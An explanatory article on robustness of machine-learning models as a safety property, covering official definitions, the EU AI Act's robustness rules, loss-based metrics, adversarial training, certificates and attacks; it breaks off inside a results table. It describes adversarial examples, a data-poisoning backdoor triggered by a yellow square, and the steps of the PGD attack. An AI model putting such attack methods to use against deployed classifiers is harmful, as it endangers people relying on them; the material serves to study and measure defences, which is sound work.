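# Robustness of Machine-Learning Models as a Safety Property, and How It Is Measured

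## What robustness means and what a model has to withstand

Robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or working conditions turn bad, whether by accident or because somebody wants the model to fail. It matters because companies and public bodies now use models where a wrong output can injure people or deny them a job. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists robot-assisted surgery and CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses of AI. Researchers mostly study robustness by disturbing a model's inputs, often after training the model in a way that should harden it, and measuring how wrong its outputs become.

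### Learning, loss and the test set

A traffic-sign classifier takes a photograph from a car's camera and outputs a probability for each of about forty signs. Developers train it on thousands of photographs labeled with the correct sign, rather than writing rules for what each sign looks like. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an image into probabilities, until the outputs closely fit the labels.

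To make "closely" precise, developers use a loss, a number for how wrong the output is on one input. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer:

loss = −ln p(right label)

If the classifier gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 on a photograph of a stop sign, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01, a confident mistake, it is 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over the training photographs. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) explain in *Machine Learning Robustness* that this average estimates the expected loss over all the inputs the model could receive, assuming that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution.

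Developers then check the result on a test set, labelled photographs that they kept out of training. They report either the average loss on this set or the clean accuracy, which is the share of undisturbed test inputs that the model gets right. A model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Suppose the classifier gives a stop sign a probability of 0.4 for "stop" and 0.3 for each of two other signs. The answer counts as correct when accuracy is calculated, but its loss is 0.92, and a little dirt on the sign might change the answer.

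If the team took all its photographs in one country during a dry summer, a low test loss is evidence only of how the model performs in dry summers in that country. Ben Braiek and Khomh consider success on such familiar data necessary but not sufficient for robustness. The test does not yet include a disturbance, meaning a change to the inputs or operating conditions that could make the model fail.

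### Five kinds of adversity

Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, surveyed 380 papers and found two main branches, robustness to natural disturbances and robustness to attacks. Most of that work concerns the inputs a model receives in use. A working classifier also depends on its training data and the system around it, so a fuller list of what it has to withstand has five entries. Measuring a model's loss on altered inputs helps assess its robustness to some of these but is nearly useless for others.

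Corruption is the easiest of these disturbances to measure. It is an accidental change to an input, such as noise, blur or fog. Low light makes a camera's pixels noisy, and snow hides part of a sign. The tester uses software to add fog to the test photographs, keeps the old labels (a stop sign in fog is still a stop sign) and averages the loss again. The artificial fog is only a substitute for real fog, like the patch of white pixels that represents snow in one of Ben Braiek and Khomh's examples.

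Sometimes a model fails on an undamaged photograph because its training set contained nothing similar. This can happen when the car enters a country with different road signs, or when a road authority introduces a new design. Researchers call this a distribution shift. Tocchetti and colleagues mention Tesla driving software that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. In medicine, a hospital may buy a different scanner or begin to treat a different group of patients. A tester can compute the model's loss under a shift only after someone has collected and labelled data from the new setting. Altering the old photographs will not produce the new country's signs, and there is no data yet to label for a gradual shift that will happen in the future.

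An attacker looks for the change that does the most damage. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues describe in *Safety and Robustness* how changing a few pixels can make a model mistake "stop" for "speed limit" with extreme confidence. Such attacks also work outside the computer. Tocchetti and colleagues cite a case in which stickers on the ground fooled Tesla's Autopilot. How much harm an attacker can do depends on the threat model, which is the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and may change. Measuring the loss under one attack shows only how much damage that attack does, and a better attack may do more.

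Attackers can also tamper with the training set, which is called data poisoning. This is feasible because developers gather much of their data from the internet or pay crowds of strangers to label it. Suppose someone adds a few hundred photographs of stop signs with a small yellow square in the corner and the label "speed limit 80". The trained classifier may then work normally until it is given an image with a yellow square. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues describe this kind of backdoor as especially concerning. Measuring the loss on clean or foggy photographs would not reveal it, because none of them contains the square. Cruder poisoning, which spoils enough labels to make the model worse overall, can be detected because it raises the loss on the ordinary test set.

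A model may also face hardware and software faults, such as a flipped bit in the memory that holds its parameters, a driver that keeps delivering the same camera frame, or an outside service that stops answering. The loss on altered inputs reveals almost nothing about these faults, because testers normally compute it for the model alone, on a working computer. The loss doesn't measure delay either, so a correct answer that arrives two seconds after the car has passed the sign has the same loss as a punctual one. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues mention inputs that take so much computation that they bring a whole system down, and even a milder delay can be fatal on the road. Engineers look for such weaknesses by fault injection, in which they cause a fault on purpose and watch what the system does.

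### Four official wordings

Tocchetti and colleagues found robustness "ill-defined", which is unsurprising given how different these causes of failure are. Even the official definitions differ, and the differences affect what a test should measure.

Software engineers defined robustness long before machine learning was common. The 1990 glossary of the IEEE, a professional body of engineers, described it as the degree to which a system can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". This definition suits a program with a specification, such as a form that expects a date and should return an error message if it receives a word, which is clearly invalid. The definition is harder to apply to an image classifier, because no written rule separates the images it should read from those it should refuse. A photograph of a sign in fog is a valid image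 file, and the classifier will return probabilities for it as it does for any other image.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC replaced correctness with performance in their definition of robustness. Their 2021 technical report, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, counts a system as robust if it can "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances", as reported in *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025). No system meets this definition if it is taken literally, because even the best image classifier can only guess when tape covers the camera lens. The definition also compares a system only with its own level of performance, so a classifier that reads just 30% of signs correctly in both sunshine and fog has maintained its level.

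The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used a milder definition in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which says a robust system maintains its performance "under a variety of circumstances". A real system can meet that definition, but someone has to specify which circumstances it covers.

Unlike the IEEE and ISO/IEC definitions, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is law. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must make the systems "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in the system's surroundings. Providers who breach their obligations risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The wording is closer in spirit to the IEEE's than to that of ISO and IEC. It includes faults, which tests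 on altered photographs do not measure, and it allows providers to achieve robustness through backup and fail-safe plans, which need not involve changing the model. Tamponi and colleagues call the provisions vague because they contain no metrics or acceptability thresholds, and the legislators acknowledged in the Act that benchmarks and measurement methods were still lacking.

### When Article 15 applies

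Article 15 is not yet binding. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but a few weeks earlier the legislators postponed the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as CV sorting, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product.

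Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised European standards, and a provider who follows them is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, describes their slow progress. The Commission requested the standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional measure, to skip the final formal vote on any draft whose public enquiry goes well. A year later, only the standard on quality management had been published.

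Robustness is among the later topics in the European work on AI standards. In May 2025, the plan was to cover accuracy and robustness in one document, according to the entry in *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body. By July 2026, a draft on transparency had that document's number, and *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from Portail Qualité, listed no robustness standard among the major European AI standards. DIN reports that a separate robustness project began on 4 August 2026. In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, offers a non-binding guide.

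The draft on cybersecurity, CEN's *prEN 18282*, is further along and went to public enquiry in May 2026. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* entry, its scope includes data poisoning and adversarial examples. A provider may therefore have to address fog under one standard and deliberately altered pixels under another, although researchers measure robustness to both with the same kind of metric.

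Outsiders have trouble following the work on standards. ISO and IEC sell their standards under copyright, so researchers often use other definitions, as Tamponi and colleagues point out. In late November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how the AI standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

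### Turning "robust" into a claim that can fail

Until such standards exist, the people who build and test a model have to specify what they mean by robustness. Ben Braiek and Khomh define a model as robust if changes from a specified domain do not push its performance below a permitted tolerance level. Tamponi and colleagues ask for the same two specifications, which they call "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". Adding the object of the test gives what Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, call a robustness claim, which states which system keeps which behaviour, under which disturbances, and to which standard.

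Here is what becomes of the sentence "this classifier is robust", with invented figures.

| Part of the claim | What the vague sentence gives | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| System | "This classifier" | Version 4 of the sign classifier, without the camera or the braking software |
| Behaviour | Nothing | The label with the highest probability is the right one |
| Disturbance | Nothing | Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on pixel values from 0 to 1, added to 10,000 named test photographs |
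| Acceptance criterion | Nothing | At least 90% of all signs right, and at least 99% of stop signs |

The criterion has two halves because an average can hide the errors that matter. If 200 of the 10,000 photographs show stop signs, a classifier could misread all of them and still score 98% overall. Which errors matter most depends on the job. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a children's video filter, for which blocking some harmless films is better than letting a harmful one through, with a shoplifting detector, whose owner may accept false alarms to catch most thieves.

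Sample size matters too. A classifier that misses 1% of stop signs has about a 13% chance (0.99^200) of classifying 200 of them without error, so even a perfect score on those 200 is rather weak support for the 99% figure. With 300 stop signs, the chance falls to about 5%.

A claim of this form is useful because it can be shown to be false, but it is also narrow. A classifier that passes may still fail in fog, under attack or with a different camera, and each of those conditions needs its own test.

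### Robust, accurate, reliable, secure, safe

Accuracy is how often the model is right under given conditions. Robustness is how well it maintains its accuracy, or another measure of performance, when conditions worsen. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues use "reliability" to mean that a system consistently does what its designers intended over time. Security is protection against attackers, and it covers more than the model's outputs. For example, a thief who copies a classifier's parameters has breached its security without changing any of its answers. Resilience usually includes recovery, so a system that fails for a second and then restores itself may count as resilient even though it was not robust. Usage is loose, and the legislators used "resilient" in Article 15 to spell out what robustness requires.

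Safety is about avoiding harm, while robustness is a separate property, and a machine can have either without the other. Still, for many machines it is fair to call robustness "a cornerstone of safety", as Ben Braiek and Khomh do.

Suppose the developers of the sign classifier labelled every temporary speed limit at roadworks "no restriction". A robust classifier would give that wrong answer in sunshine, in fog and under attack, and its loss would be low in all these conditions because the test set has the same mistaken labels. The car would then drive into the roadworks at full speed. In other cases, the system's purpose is harmful. The EU bans emotion recognition in workplaces, and making such a system work equally well in bad light would only make it more effective at what the ban is meant to stop.

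A classifier that fails in the lightest mist is fragile, but an airport shuttle that uses it may still be quite safe if the shuttle runs at walking pace on a fixed route and stops when a separate sensor detects poor visibility. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues count the way a system stops operating as part of its safety, and the shuttle does this well. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a software counterpart, a detector that identifies inputs unlike the training data so that the system can disregard the model's output. But someone must then show that the sensor or detector works in mist, which is a robustness claim about a different component.

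### Four ways to harden a model

Developers can try four common techniques when a model is too fragile. In adversarial training, they generate adversarial examples against the model as it learns and train it on them. In data augmentation, they add altered copies of the training inputs, or generated inputs, to the training set. In feature engineering, they choose, transform or remove the input variables that the model may use. In an ensemble, they combine the outputs of several models into one.

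Using one of these techniques does not show that it worked, and Owotogbe and colleagues warn against confusing methods that improve robustness with methods that assess it. After training the sign classifier on foggy photographs, a developer still has to measure how much loss remains in fog, and on which photographs.

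## Loss as a measure of robustness

The same sign classifier can have a low loss on ordinary photographs, a higher loss in fog, and a very high loss under attack. Researchers use a separate formula for each of these losses.

### Three formulas

Let L(x, y) be the loss on an input x whose right label is y. Let E stand for the average over the inputs the model will meet. The clean loss is what the ordinary test loss estimates:

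clean loss = E[ L(x, y) ]

For corruptions, testers draw up a list of k kinds, c₁ to cₖ, and average the loss over all of them:

corruption loss = (1/k) × ( E[ L(c₁(x), y) ] + … + E[ L(cₖ(x), y) ] )

The result depends on which perturbations are tested. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, found that networks trained on one kind of blur were also robust to three other kinds. They therefore included only one blur in their list of perturbations, since including all four would have counted much the same robustness four times.

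For deliberate disturbances, the usual quantity is the robust loss, on which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their work:

robust loss = E[ max L(x + δ, y) ], where the maximum runs over every change δ in the perturbation set S

For each input, the formula takes the highest loss that any allowed change can cause, then averages these losses over the inputs. An attack searches for the maximum but can miss the worst change, so the measured value may be too low.

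Mądry and colleagues point out that a robust loss near zero would guarantee that no allowed change could fool the model. Take the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the right label. When the model answers wrongly, some other label got at least as much probability as the right one, so p is at most 0.5 and the loss is at least 0.69. If the true robust loss is 0.069, at most a tenth of the inputs can have a loss that high, so robust accuracy is at least 90%.

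The robust loss can't be lower than the clean loss, as long as S, the set of allowed changes, includes leaving the input unchanged. It can be lower than the corruption loss, because a corruption such as fog changes an image much more than S usually allows.

### How large a change may be

S usually contains every change up to a certain size, which can be measured in more than one way. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and horses, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. That makes 3,072 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. The L-infinity size of a change is the largest change to any one of these numbers. The L2 size is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

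A common L-infinity limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets an attacker change all 3,072 numbers in an image, each by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. A common L2 limit is 0.5, which lets the attacker change one number by half its range, or every number by about 2.3 steps. Changing every number by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 size of 1.74, far over the L2 limit. A robust loss therefore means little unless the tester states both the distance measure and the limit.

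### Wrong answers and wrong probabilities

Training algorithms need a loss that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, such as cross-entropy. To report results, researchers mostly count errors using the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Its robust version is 1 if any allowed change to the input produces a wrong answer. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) follows the usual practice of training networks with smooth losses and evaluating them with the 0/1 version.

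Error rate and loss can rank models differently. Suppose two classifiers each label ten attacked photographs of road signs. Classifier A gets nine right, giving the right label a probability of 0.99 each time, but gives it only 0.0001 on the tenth. Classifier B gets eight right, with a probability of 0.8 for the right label, and misses two, with a probability of 0.4. A has the lower error rate, 10% against 20%, but its average cross-entropy is 0.93 and B's is 0.36, because A gave the right label almost no probability in its one mistake. Braking software that acts on the top label would do better with A, while software that passes doubtful signs to a second sensor might do better with B.

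Depending on the loss function and the data, minimising the robust loss may not minimise the robust error. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) calls a loss "adversarially consistent" for a given data distribution if driving its robust version to its minimum also drives the robust error to its minimum.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examines how robustness grows with computing power and plots an "adversarial loss" that mixes performance on clean and attacked images. This loss is sensible to minimise in training, but its name can mislead because it is not the robust loss defined above.

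### A worked example

Suppose a linear classifier has 100 features, each with a weight of 0.1. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the sum is positive and "no" if it is negative. The margin is the size of this sum, counted as positive if the output is right and negative if it is wrong. An input whose right output is "yes" has a margin of 0.8, and a disturbance can raise or lower each feature by 0.1.

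If the directions are random, each feature raises or lowers the margin by 0.01, and most of these changes cancel out. The standard deviation of the total change is 0.01 × √100 = 0.1, so the margin is usually between 0.7 and 0.9. For the margin to reach zero, at least 90 of the 100 changes would have to lower it, and the chance of that is about 1.5 in 10¹⁷.

An attacker who knows the weights can lower every feature by 0.1. Each of the 100 changes reduces the margin by 0.01, so none of them cancel out. The margin falls by 1.0, from 0.8 to −0.2, and the answer flips.

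For a linear classifier with two labels, cross-entropy takes the form of the logistic loss:

logistic loss = ln(1 + e^(−margin))

The loss is 0.37 at a margin of 0.8, and its average over the random changes is the same to two decimal places. At a margin of −0.2, the loss is 0.80. A tester who tried a million random changes would report that the disturbance is harmless, although a change of the same size per feature can make the classifier wrong.

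For a linear classifier under an L-infinity limit ε, the worst change lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 10 here. Under an L2 limit, it lowers the margin by ε times the length of the weight vector, which is 1 here. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives adversarial examples from both quantities. In this example, an L-infinity change of 0.08 is enough to erase the margin, whereas an L2 change has to reach 0.8. The classifier is therefore robust within 0.1 of this input under L2 but not under L-infinity.

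The gap between the worst change and a random one widens as the number of features grows. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives the effect of the worst L-infinity change on a linear model's output as ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of features. The effect of a random change grows only with the square root of n. With equal weights on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the worst change would move the output about 55 times as far as a typical random one. Neural networks are not linear, but the paper argues that the same mechanism accounts for much of their vulnerability to such changes.

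Some researchers think worst-case robustness is the wrong measure for many uses. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure "probabilistic robustness", the probability that the model is right after a random change of limited size to the input. On the input above, this probability is practically 1, while the robust accuracy is 0. They argue that many applications only need to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold. That seems fair for a noisy sensor, but it doesn't help against someone who chooses the change. In a comparison of 229 models and 13 training methods, they found that adversarial training usually improved both probabilistic and worst-case robustness. Methods aimed at random changes kept more clean accuracy but protected less well against attacks.

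### What "loss after adversarial training" can mean

The word "loss" alone does not specify what was measured. It might refer to the clean loss, which shows how much training for robustness worsens a model's performance on ordinary inputs, but cannot show that the model became robust or stayed so. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracks test images on which a network was robust at its best point in training but fragile by the end. The final network still classified most of these images correctly when they were unaltered, but its accuracy on them was close to zero under the largest allowed change.

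A reported loss might also be the loss on attacked training data. A low value shows that the training algorithm succeeded on the inputs it used, which can be a badly misleading sign of robustness on new data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point this loss keeps falling while the loss on attacked new data rises. In their CIFAR-10 experiment with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% partway through training and then rose to 51.4% by the end. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5% with a limit of 4/255. A developer who watched only the training loss would have kept the worse model. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes the same pattern, which is more severe at larger limits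 than at 2/255. The lower error figures from Rice and colleagues are slightly too low because they used the test set to pick the best point in training, a bias that a separate validation set would avoid.

Under the same attack, low loss on new data is better evidence of robustness than low loss on training data, because it shows that the model's resistance carries over to inputs it wasn't trained on. But the model may have learned to resist only that attack. Measuring the loss on new data under a different attack tests this.

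Laugros and colleagues measured how much of its clean accuracy a network kept under attack. They had trained it on examples from FGSM, an attack that alters the image in a single step. The network kept 62% of its clean accuracy under FGSM and 27% under PGD, which takes several smaller steps. Both figures assume an attacker who can see inside the network. When the researchers computed the attacks on a different network and transferred them, the original network kept 96% and 97%. A report could therefore accurately give this network a score of 0.27 or 0.97, depending on the attack and the threat model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) warns that such mismatches between the attacks used in training and testing undermine confidence in the result.

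The same distinctions apply to data augmentation. After training a model on photographs with artificial fog, a developer can measure its loss on clean photographs, on the foggy training photographs, on new photographs with the same fog, or on new photographs with a different disturbance. Laugros and colleagues trained a network on ten common disturbances. On those ten, it kept an average of 97% of its clean accuracy, compared with 85% for an ordinary network. Under attacks by someone with access to its internals, it kept between 1% and 8% of its clean accuracy, almost the same as the ordinary network.

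Testers can also score a model on faults that differ from those in its training data. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) test models that predict quantities such as air pollution and road traffic from sensor readings. They augment the training data with seven families of sensor fault, then score the models on eight other faults. On the traffic data, augmentation consistently limited the rise in error. On the air quality and wind turbine data, it helped in some training runs and hurt in others.

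When a model uses engineered features, the tester also has to decide where to introduce the disturbance. If a classifier uses the edges in a photograph, noise should be added to the photograph before the edges are extracted. Adding noise to the finished features tests something different, as does an attack by someone who knows the edge-finding step. The clean loss can again be misleading. Windmann and colleagues tried a method that rescales each window of sensor readings before the model uses it. On two of their four datasets, the method lowered the average clean error but raised the average error under the worst fault.

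An attack used to measure an ensemble's robustness has to target the combined output. An adversarial example made against one member may not fool the others, so a low ensemble loss on such examples shows mainly that the members fail on different inputs. An attacker who knows about the whole ensemble will look for a change that fools most members at once.

### Compared with what?

The absolute loss or accuracy under a disturbance is what users will experience. By itself, however, it doesn't separate a model that resists fog from a model that is simply good at reading signs. Many researchers therefore divide:

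robustness ratio = disturbed accuracy / clean accuracy

Laugros and colleagues use this ratio. The Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017) also uses it, but allows any measure of usefulness in place of accuracy. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors, uses one minus the relative drop in accuracy, which equals the ratio. It argues that the ratio can be compared across models and datasets because it does not depend on absolute performance.

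That independence is also the trouble with it, as three invented sign classifiers show.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in fog | Accuracy ratio (higher is better) | Error ratio (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 96% | 0.97 | 4.0 |
| B | 80% | 72% | 0.90 | 1.4 |
| C | 30% | 30% | 1.00 | 1.0 |

A poor model can do well on this measure, as it can under the ISO/IEC definition. Classifier C has a perfect ratio, and so would a model that answered "stop" to every photograph. The last column divides errors instead of accuracies, as some benchmarks do, and this reverses the order of A and B. A's error rate quadruples in fog, from 1% to 4%, but A is still by far the most accurate classifier in fog.

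A model can have a good error ratio even when its clean error is poor. Windmann and colleagues tested Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecasting model. Its clean error was no better than that of a naive forecaster that repeats the last reading on the air quality data, and was worse on the wind turbine data. Yet on both datasets, its error ratio under the worst fault was the second best of the seven forecasters. They report the clean error, the error under the worst fault and the ratio between them, and conclude that none can replace the others. On the traffic data, for example, adversarial training lowered the error under faults but made the ratio worse.

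There are several ways to correct the ratio. *CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark for models that read charts, adds a term for absolute performance. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) also compares the model's clean error with a naive model's and calls the quotient headroom. If a model's clean error is a fifth of the naive model's, its error can grow fivefold before it is no better than the naive model. The ImageNet-C score for image corruptions uses an older network as its baseline. *MSC-Bench* (2025), a test for driving systems, reports both a ratio to the model's own clean accuracy and a comparison with a baseline model.

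Engineers in industry also often compare a model's behaviour under disturbance with its own undisturbed behaviour. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a procedure from the French research programme Confiance.ai. The engineer sets the largest tolerable deviation from the undisturbed behaviour. If the model slightly exceeds that limit, the engineer can weaken the disturbance until the model passes. The result is the amount of disturbance the model tolerates.

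To measure what a hardening technique contributed, a developer needs to test an untreated model of the same kind in the same way. Robustness papers often omit this comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made it for 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard, in four test settings. Their average clean accuracy was 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points below that of the best untreated model. The gap was 3.5 to 17.5 points when they were compared with untreated models of the same or a similar architecture, which is the fairer test of the technique.

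Bunzel declines to fold this cost and the gain in robust accuracy into one number. The Software Engineering Institute does combine them, by bringing in the probability q that someone manipulates an input. Hardening is worthwhile if

q × benefit under attack > (1 − q) × cost without attack

Bunzel's averages give a rough estimate of how common attacks must be before hardening raises overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, the hardened models have a robust accuracy of 53%, but on unaltered inputs they are 7.6 points less accurate than similar architectures. If an untreated model gets nothing right under attack, which is close to what Laugros and colleagues observed in theirs, hardening raises overall accuracy when attackers alter more than about 12% of the inputs. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with a hundred classes, robust accuracy is 32%, the loss on unaltered inputs is 17.5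 points and the break-even point is about 35%. Few systems face attacks that often. But the calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and an error that an attacker has chosen may do far more harm than an ordinary one, in which case hardening is worthwhile at a much lower rate of attack.

### When the radius is too large

A weakness of the robust loss is that it uses the same limit on the size of a change around every input. Suppose a photograph of a cat and one of a dog lie 0.15 apart, and the test requires the right answer everywhere within a radius of 0.1 around each. The point halfway between them is 0.075 from both, so it falls within both radii. Any label a model gives that point is wrong for at least one of the photographs, so every model has a robust error of at least one half on this pair.

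If the two inputs are closer still, a useless model can have a lower robust error than an accurate one. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, consider two equally common inputs of different classes, each within the radius of the other. A model that labels both correctly has a robust error of 1, because each input has a neighbour with the other label inside its radius. A constant model, which gives the same answer to everything, is wrong on one input and right throughout the radius of the other, so its robust error is 1/2. Training for the lowest robust error would therefore pick the constant model. The robustness ratio also ranks it higher, with a score of 1 against 0 for the accurate model. A model can label every input correctly and have a robust error of zero only if the classes lie at least two radii apart.

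Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether images with different labels are too close together for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in L-infinity distance, and a perturbation radius of 0.031 requires a separation of only 0.062, twice the radius. They also found enough separation in three other image datasets, after setting aside a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. They proved that when classes are this far apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The usual radii therefore seem not to force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness on standard benchmarks.

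Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered, within the 8/255 limit, to fool their best model. From this small study they estimate that people would get only about 90% of attacked images right, because roughly one altered image in ten no longer fits its original label. Measuring the distances between photographs in the collection, as Yang and colleagues did, can't reveal this, because the nearest photograph of a frog may be far from a photograph of a bird while an image that merely looks like a frog is close by. If the estimate is right, a model with 100% robust accuracy at this radius would have to give answers that people would reject.

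Chowdhury and Urner propose letting the radius vary with the data. In the version that a tester can compute,

radius around x = c × distance from x to the nearest example with a different label

and the adaptive robust loss is the share of examples for which the model is not right throughout this radius. If c is at most 1/2, the regions around examples with different labels never overlap. The cat and the dog each get a radius of 0.075, and a model that switches its answer exactly halfway between them passes on both. An example whose nearest rival is 0.8 away gets a radius of 0.4, so the test becomes stricter where there is room. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) independently proposes regions that follow the data in a similar way.

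The idea removes the contradiction, but it is hard to apply to images. One mislabelled duplicate shrinks an image's radius to zero, while elsewhere the radii are too large. On CIFAR-10, with c at 1/2, every training image would get a radius of at least 0.106, or 27/255. That is more than three times the limit at which Bartoldson and colleagues already found images that had lost their label. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found that measured distances between classes were also a poor guide for training. The training radius that gave the best overall accuracy was less than a fifth of the radius the distances suggested on CIFAR-10, and about twice the suggested radius on simple two-dimensional data.

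Varying the radius doesn't make the worst change easier to find, either. Chowdhury and Urner suggest checking the model's answers at random points around each example. In the linear example with 100 features, that check would almost certainly miss the change that flips the answer.

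## Testing by attack and proof by certificate

To compute a robust loss exactly, a tester would need to find the worst allowed change to every test input. There are far too many changes to try them all. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can move by up to 8 brightness steps either way, the image has up to 17^3072 possible versions, a number with 3,780 digits. A short formula gave the worst change for the linear classifier with 100 features, but a neural network has no such formula because its loss rises and falls irregularly as the image changes.

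Testers therefore bound robust accuracy from above and below. An attack can miss the worst allowed change, so the loss under attack is a lower bound on robust loss, and the accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no allowed change alters the model's output on a given input. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model gets right with such a proof, is a lower bound on robust accuracy. It can be lower than robust accuracy because a model may be robust on an input where the proof fails.

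Suppose a model survives attack on 75% of its test inputs and has certificates for 60%. Its robust accuracy is somewhere between the two. It fails on at least 25% of the inputs, and whether it is robust on the remaining 15% is unknown. A stronger attack could lower the 75% and a better proof method could raise the 60%, without any change to the model.

The lower bound from certification and the upper bound from attack occasionally almost meet. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that had a certified accuracy of 93.32%. It still classified 93.96% of the digits correctly under attack, so only 64 of the 10,000 test digits were neither certified nor successfully attacked. The paper that introduced the classifier had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, so its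 attack had missed failures on more than 2% of the digits.

### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss, which shows for each input value whether raising it would raise the loss, and how steeply. Training algorithms use gradients to adjust a model's parameters. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made popular. Under an L-infinity limit it works like this:

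1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every colour value.
3. Move every value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value has moved too far from the original, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often between 20 and 1,000 times, then try again from other random starts and keep the most harmful result.

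Steps 2 to 4 fit in one line:

new x = Proj( x + step size × sign(gradient of L at x) )

On the linear classifier, where an attacker may change each feature by 0.1, PGD starting from the original input with a step size of 0.025 reaches the worst allowed change in four steps. The margin falls from 0.8 to 0.55, 0.30, 0.05 and finally −0.2. The projection undoes any further steps. This case is easy because the gradient points the same way everywhere. In a neural network, the gradient's direction varies with the input, and PGD can get stuck where no small step raises the loss, although a much worse change exists elsewhere.

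### Four attacks in one

Croce and Hein blame much of PGD's unreliability on its fixed step size and on the cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the right label a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of this loss is so small that a computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack with no direction in which to change the input. A developer can cause this, even by accident, by applying a large constant multiplier to the scores that the model converts into probabilities, which changes neither the model's answers nor its weaknesses.

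Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. The first is APGD, a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress slows and resumes from the best point so far. The second is APGD aimed at nine wrong labels in turn, with a different loss. That loss is a ratio of differences between scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and keeps those that help.

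A model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. The following results from Croce and Hein are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly, with a limit of about 8/255.

| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
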